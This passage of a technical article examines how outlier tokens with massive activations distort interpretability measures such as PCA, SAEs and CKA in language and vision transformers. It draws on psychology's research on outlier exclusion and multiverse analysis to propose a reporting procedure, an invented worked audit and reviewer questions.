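GPT-2 shows the opposite risk. Removing PC1 from one block had almost no effect, but replacing it in the middle layer raised the loss by 0.80 nats. Other blocks probably add enough along the same direction to compensate for what was removed. If an edit to one block has little effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't need the edited value.

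### Swapping directions and norms

Naihin and Stambler tested whether a model uses a vector's length. They took 500 random pairs of tokens from different prompts in Qwen3-8B and replaced either the direction or the length of one token's vector with that of the other. They measured the change in the predicted probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Replacing the direction changed the output 219 times as much as replacing the length.

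RMSNorm makes it likely that direction matters much more than norm, but the exact factor depends on how much each is changed. Most ordinary tokens have similar norms, so swapping norms between them is a small edit, while a new direction replaces everything the vector encodes. In a second test, the researchers compared giving a token a random direction with multiplying its norm by 0.5 to 5. Changing the direction had 2.2 times the effect of changing the norm at layer 9, 3.5 times at layer 18 and 11.6 times at layer 27.

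Neither figure provides much evidence about outlier tokens. They make up about 0.8% of tokens at layer 18 of this model's base version, so 500 random pairs would include only about eight outliers. The experiment supports ignoring ordinary differences in norm, but not reducing an outlier's norm, which would let later blocks rotate the vector much further.

### When the edit itself does the damage

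Deleting massive activations has the same side effect as capping them, but in a stronger form. For the earlier example token (1000, 500, 2, −1), the result is:

| | Residual stream | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (1000, 500, 2, −1) | (1.789, 0.894, 0.004, −0.002) |
| Large entries set to zero | (0, 0, 2, −1) | (0, 0, 1.789, −0.894) |

The last two entries are 500 times as large as before when they reach the next block. The model loses the sink's fixed key and must also process a vector unlike any it processed during training. A huge loss after zeroing shows that the model performs badly on the edited vector. It does not measure how much information the deleted value contained, and the Llama 2 results show how much the two can differ.

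Replacing a value with one from the same kind of token in another text avoids most of this problem, because the model produced the replacement value itself. But the combination of that value with the rest of the vector may still be new. Checking that the edited vector's norm and its largest entries after RMSNorm stay within their usual ranges would catch the worst cases.

Average loss can also miss the behaviour of interest. In Gemma-2-9B, removing PC2 lowered the loss on Wikipedia text from 2.76 to 2.67, but PC2 may still be useful for other text or tasks. Testing a claim about refusals or arithmetic requires measuring that behaviour.

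### What the excluded tokens contain

How much information an outlier token can contain depends on which tokens it can attend to. In a language model that processes text from left to right, a BOS token at the start cannot contain any information about the text that follows. An outlier on the first full stop can include information from the words before it. In a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and treats each patch as a token, an outlier can include information from the entire image.

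Delisle and Tan tested what PC1 encodes in their eight language models by using it to predict several quantities with linear regression. PC1 alone explained at most 1.4% of the variation in how common the current token is, while the activations without PC1 explained 92% to 94%. PC1 explained more of the variation in position in the text, at 17% to 26%.

PC1 also explained 32% of the variation in how unexpected the next token was in Llama, and 15% to 19% in Gemma, but at most 6% in the models without a BOS token. This is probably because the first word after a BOS token is hard to predict without earlier text, and PC1 marks exactly that position. PC1 seems to indicate where a text begins much more than the text's content. Removing it can still matter for a study of position. In Gemma-2-9B, doing so reduced the share of variation in position that the activations explain from 97% to 68%.

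#### High-norm patches and registers

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that some patches in vision transformers have very large norms, and that these patches lie in background areas with little detail. They proposed that the model reuses these patches to store information about the whole image, so they added register tokens, which correspond to no part of the image, to store it instead. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, identified the neurons that create the large norms and redirected their output to a register added to an already trained model.

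Delisle and Tan measured how registers change the activations of DINOv2-base. They trained their SAEs only on patches, leaving out the registers.

| Version | PC1's share of variance | Largest norm relative to the median | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 96.2% | 57 | 1.3% | 34.3% |
| Register added later, 2 neurons redirected | 75.7% | 19 | 8.5% | 34.9% |
| Register added later, 50 neurons redirected | 4.0% | 2.3 | 41.5% | 42.9% |
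| Trained with registers | 4.0% | 1.7 | 42.8% | 44.1% |

With registers, the SAEs' total FVU is more than 30 times as high, but their content error is only about 1.3 times as high. The registers make the score more informative by moving the outlier to a token outside the analysis. Researchers then don't have to drop any patches, but they still have to explain the registers to account fully for the model.

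Sun and colleagues disagree with Darcet and colleagues about what registers do. Sun's group found massive activations in vision transformers at fixed coordinates but on varying patches, and concluded that these activations and the registers both act as fixed biases, with values that do not depend on the image. Replacing each register with its average over many images would test this, because the replacement should hurt performance only if registers store information about the image.

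In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) report an experiment relevant to this dispute. They trained separate SAEs on the registers and high-norm patches of DINOv2-small, set five features to zero in each image, and measured how much the final patch vectors changed. The table gives the drop in cosine similarity between the original and changed vectors.

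| SAE trained on | Five most active features removed | Five least active features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | 48.17% | 47.05% |
| High-norm patches | 0.31% | 0.28% |
| All tokens, model without registers | 0.65% | 0.30% |
| All tokens, model with registers | 7.86% | 7.39% |

Varma and colleagues conclude that register features are about 150 times as important as high-norm patch features. The last column makes this doubtful, because removing the least active features should have changed almost nothing. The SAE itself may be the cause, since the experiment replaces each activation with a reconstruction, and reconstructions from the two specialised SAEs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 to the originals. Inserting the reconstruction with no features removed would show how much damage it does alone. The factor of 150 also compares two models, since the registers and the high-norm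 patches come from separate versions of DINOv2.

The researchers attribute the similar results to a threshold. Replacing one of the four registers with a mean lowered similarity by about 0.01, but replacing a second lowered it by about 0.50. An analyst who tested the registers one at a time would have concluded that none mattered.

If each register was set to its own average over images, this result contradicts the fixed-bias view, because a fixed value would have survived the edit. If the average also covered other tokens, the edit would have removed even a fixed value, as using the overall mean did in Llama.

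Varma and colleagues also report that features of high-norm patches mostly concern texture and background, while register features concern objects and other high-level concepts. They labelled each feature by having a model caption the patches where it was most active. High-norm patches tend to lie in the background, so the captions would describe background even if the tokens stored information about the whole image. A comparison with CLIP, a model that links images to text, agreed with the labels. A more direct test would be to predict an image's main object from one high-norm patch in its background.

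#### A first token that carries content

Recent methods deliberately put information into the attention sink of language models. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) lets the first token attend to the whole prompt at a single layer while the model processes the prompt. All other attention and the model's weights stay the same.

To see what the token then contained, they compared its vector with the average vector of the other tokens in each of 500 prompts. The closest match was the right prompt in up to 68% of cases in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and up to 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% by chance.

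The new content also changed how the models used the token. Attention to it fell by 2 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 52 in Qwen3-VL-8B. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 60.9% in Llama, compared with 57.3% for the best competing method, and 78.6% in Qwen3-VL, compared with 77.3%. For each model and benchmark, the researchers used a tenth of the questions to choose the best layer and the rest to measure accuracy.

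Zhu and colleagues point out that the smaller shift in attention came with the larger gain, so a weaker sink alone does not explain the improvement. They do not separate the effect of the token's content from that of the redirected attention. Inserting the summary of a different prompt would help separate the two, because the sink would still change but the token's content would be wrong.

In a standard model with a BOS token, excluding that token's vector loses no information about the particular text, but in a model modified in this way, the same rule would discard a summary of the entire prompt.

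## Fixing the rule in advance and reporting it

An analyst who decides how to treat outlier tokens after seeing the results can produce a finding through that decision alone. Five detection rules, three treatments (exclusion, clipping and reweighting) and the option of leaving out the BOS token allow 30 versions of one analysis, even before the analyst chooses a cutoff. The best evidence on how this freedom affects results comes from psychology, where researchers often remove extreme values before comparing groups of people.

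### How removing outliers creates false positives

With the usual significance threshold, 5% of studies without a real effect should still report one, which is a false positive. *The hazards of dealing with response time outliers* simulated experiments in which two conditions had identical distributions of response times, and counted a false positive if any of several outlier methods gave a significant difference. Choosing among three methods doubled the false-positive rate, and choosing among six tripled it. These rates are lower than the 14% and 26% that independent tests would give, because the methods share most of their data and their results overlap.

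*Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out that trying several cutoffs also makes real effects easier to detect. That matters when each participant costs money, but it is a weak justification in activation research, where an analyst who wants more sensitivity can usually run more text.

A single fixed rule can also do harm. Bakker and Wicherts simulated typical psychological data in *Outlier removal, sum scores, and the inflation of the type I error* (2014). According to *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed* (Karch, 2024), automatically removing outliers before a t test produced false-positive rates as high as 20% in those simulations. Bakker and Wicherts instead recommend rank-based or trimmed tests on the full data, which kept the rate at its nominal level and lost little sensitivity.

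André (2021), in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, found false-positive rates of up to 43% when researchers applied the cutoff separately within each condition. Suppose two groups have the same true average, but by chance their sample means are 500 and 480 milliseconds, both with a standard deviation of 100. A limit of two standard deviations keeps values from 300 to 700 in the first group and from 280 to 680 in the second, so a value of 690 would be kept only in the first group and a value of 290 only in the second. This widens the chance gap between the means, and trimming also makes each group look less variable than it is. André therefore recommends exclusion rules that don't depend on the hypothesis, such as one cutoff for all the data.

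Karch replied that using a common cutoff for both groups fails when the groups differ. It removes mostly low values from the lower group and high values from the higher one, which usually shrinks the difference. In one simulated case with skewed data, the estimate was 16% too small at every sample size. The 95% confidence interval contained the true difference 86% of the time in the smallest samples and never in the largest, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong number. When the groups had equal means but one had four times the variance, a common cutoff of three standard deviations gave false positives in 61% of simulations.

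A second reply, *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, defends separate cutoffs where a shared cutoff would worsen selection bias. It concludes that the right rule depends on how the extreme values arise. Researchers know a good deal about how massive activations arise.

Undisclosed exclusions make this hard to check. *Outlier Removal and the Relation with Reporting Errors* (Bakker and Wicherts, 2014) found that 41% of the psychology articles that reported no outlier removal had t tests whose degrees of freedom did not match the stated sample size. Some of these mismatches may come from missing data. The study found no link between reported removal and weaker evidence, but its comparison group may have included articles with undisclosed removals.

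### One experiment, 120 data sets

*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) proposes running an analysis on every data set that reasonable processing choices could produce. Steegen et al. reanalysed two published studies of whether the effect of fertility on women's religiosity depends on their relationship status. The first study had 275 participants and reported a significant result (p = 0.012). Steegen et al. listed alternative ways to define high fertility, estimate the next cycle, classify relationships and exclude participants, most of them taken from the original researchers' other papers. These choices gave 120 data sets, only 7 of which produced a significant result.

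In the second study, 88 of 210 data sets did. The outcome depended heavily on how to classify one ambiguous answer, "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or one in a relationship. A clearer question would have removed that choice and cut the number of data sets to a third.

Preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting data, does not replace this exercise. It stops them from picking the best result, but readers still see the result of only one analysis. *For Statistical Transparency* (2016), a response to the proposal, adds that a hypothesis stated in advance can itself lead researchers to construct data that support it.

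Researchers also have to judge which options to include in a multiverse. *The Comet Toolbox*, which applies the method to brain networks, warns that poorly justified options can obscure a plausible effect. *The Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool for defining multiverse analyses* offers a filter that keeps only pipelines meeting a stated equivalence criterion on pilot data or a subset of participants.

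### What carries over to activations

Easy access to new data removes much of the danger from chance findings. An analyst who has tried 30 versions of an analysis can choose one and repeat it unchanged on new text, where a lucky result will usually disappear. However, new text doesn't correct a biased rule, as Karch's simulations show. It also doesn't add models, so a claim about language models in general still depends on how many models the study tested.

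Tokens from the same text are not independent observations, so error estimates should use each text as the unit. Delisle and Tan did this for their feature rankings by resampling 75 whole articles 1,000 times.

Outlier tokens are also easier to predict than careless participants. Short et al. (2026), in a guide to multiverse analysis, note that processing choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis. Choices about outlier tokens can have one, because the analyst can use the norms to identify extreme tokens before computing any result.

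Karch's objection is much weaker when the norms have a clear gap, because a cutoff inside the gap removes no ordinary tokens and so cannot distort their average. If the norms form a continuum, the objection applies in full, and basing the cutoff on the median absolute deviation does not avoid it. *Comparison of Different Response Time Outlier Exclusion Methods* found that rules based on this measure were among those with false-positive rates of 10% to about 25%.

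Applying the multiverse idea here requires separating treatments that estimate different quantities. *Visualizing vastness* explains that a multiverse analysis starts from a single target quantity and varies how to estimate it. Cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm fit that description if all three are meant to isolate the same tokens, and disagreement between them then suggests that the result is fragile. Keeping all tokens usually answers a different question from excluding the outliers. Steegen et al. suggest averaging p-values across a multiverse as a possible first summary, but an average across these two treatments would not estimate any particular quantity.

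### A procedure

1. **State the target quantity.** Name the layer, the kind and length of text, the tokens included and the weight of each.
2. **Set the rule on separate text.** Look only at norms and token positions, not at the result. Delisle and Tan likewise kept separate sets of articles for calibration, feature ranking and validation.
3. **Apply the rule identically.** Within one model, use the same cutoff for every condition. Across models, use the same multiple of each model's own median, because a common number could remove every token of a model with large norms. If the analysis compares models token by token, drop any token that is an outlier in either.
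4. **Compute the result under at least four treatments:** all tokens, exclusion, clipping and reweighting. Say in advance which one estimates the target.
5. **Report ordinary and outlier tokens separately.** *A note on detecting statistical outliers in psychophysical data* gives similar advice, which is to keep showing excluded points and to check whether any conclusion depends on leaving them out.
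6. **Add a random-direction control.** If the treatment removes PC1, repeat it with a random direction. When Delisle and Tan bypassed a random direction in DINOv2, content FVU was no better than with a standard SAE, so the small gain from bypassing PC1 was specific to that direction.
7. **Report the share of tokens removed and the exact cutoff,** for each model and condition. The cutoff should be the one the code used. Delisle and Tan disclose that a counting error turned their intended minimum firing rate for features, 0.001, into about 0.00094.

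The dropped-data check described earlier can follow, to find out whether some other small group of tokens controls what remains.

### A worked audit

In an invented example, a researcher finds a linear CKA of 1.00 between the middle layers of models A and B and concludes that the models represent a text collection similarly. The collection has 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, and the models share a tokenizer.

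The claim is about how the models represent words, so the researcher needs the CKA over ordinary tokens. Before computing it, the researcher decides that a score of at least 0.70 will count as "alike". In 200 other passages, every first token has a norm of 100 in both models and every other token has a norm of 1. The researcher sets the cutoff at 10 times the median norm. Halving or doubling the cutoff selects the same tokens. In the main collection, the rule flags the same 1,000 of 128,000 tokens (0.8%) in both models.

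To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the ordinary vectors average to zero, lie at right angles to the outliers and have a participation ratio of 50 in both models. The outliers all share one direction within each model. Then

CKA = (a² + b · s) / (a² + b)

Here s is the CKA over ordinary tokens, ε = 1/128 is the share of outliers, and L is their norm after treatment. The outliers create the variance a = ε(1 − ε)L², and the ordinary tokens contribute b = (1 − ε)² / 50. For L = 100, a² is about 6,000 and b is about 0.02, so s has practically no effect on the score. Capping the norm at 3 reduces a² to about 0.005.

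The table shows two possible outcomes. For the further control in the last column, the researcher pairs each ordinary token in model A with a random ordinary token in model B but leaves the first tokens in place. This removes any real correspondence between words.

| Treatment | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exclusion | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
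| Clipping: norms capped at 3 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Reweighting: all norms set to 1 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| PC1 removed from both models | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Random direction removed from both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In outcome 1, the claim holds, although the original score did not support it. The published score should be 0.85 over 127,000 ordinary tokens, reported with the cutoff, the percentage of tokens removed (0.8%) and the other scores.

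In outcome 2, the researcher has to narrow the claim. Both models produce an extreme vector for the first token of each passage, but their ordinary tokens are only weakly similar, scoring 0.30. The clipped score is higher, at 0.44, only because the remaining outliers alone produce 0.20. The average of the first four scores, 0.51, describes neither the ordinary tokens nor the full set.

The score of 1.00 is the correct CKA over all tokens, but it reflects only the shared positions of the outliers. The researcher should therefore describe the outliers separately, by their positions and norms. A CKA over the outlier tokens alone would be undefined here because their vectors are identical within each model. In real models, where these vectors are nearly identical, it would depend on the small differences between them.

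### Questions for a paper that does not mention these tokens

A reviewer can start with what the paper does report:

- Does the number of activations match the number of tokens in the text?
- Did the input include a BOS token, and was the model trained with one?
- Does this model have massive activations at the layer and token positions studied?
- Does the method square the norms, as variance, principal components and linear CKA do, or average over short texts?
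- Do the conditions differ in length, punctuation or prompt format, and so in their share of outlier tokens?
- How much of the variance lies along PC1, with and without the tokens of extreme norm?
- How many treatments did the researchers try, and did they choose one before seeing the result?
- Does the conclusion refer to ordinary words or to everything the model processes?

If every measurement comes from one late token with an ordinary norm, as at the decision token in Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers need only report that norm next to the median and state that no other position entered the analysis. If a paper reports a similarity close to 1 or a nearly perfect reconstruction over all tokens, the reviewer should ask for the same score on ordinary tokens before accepting the claim.
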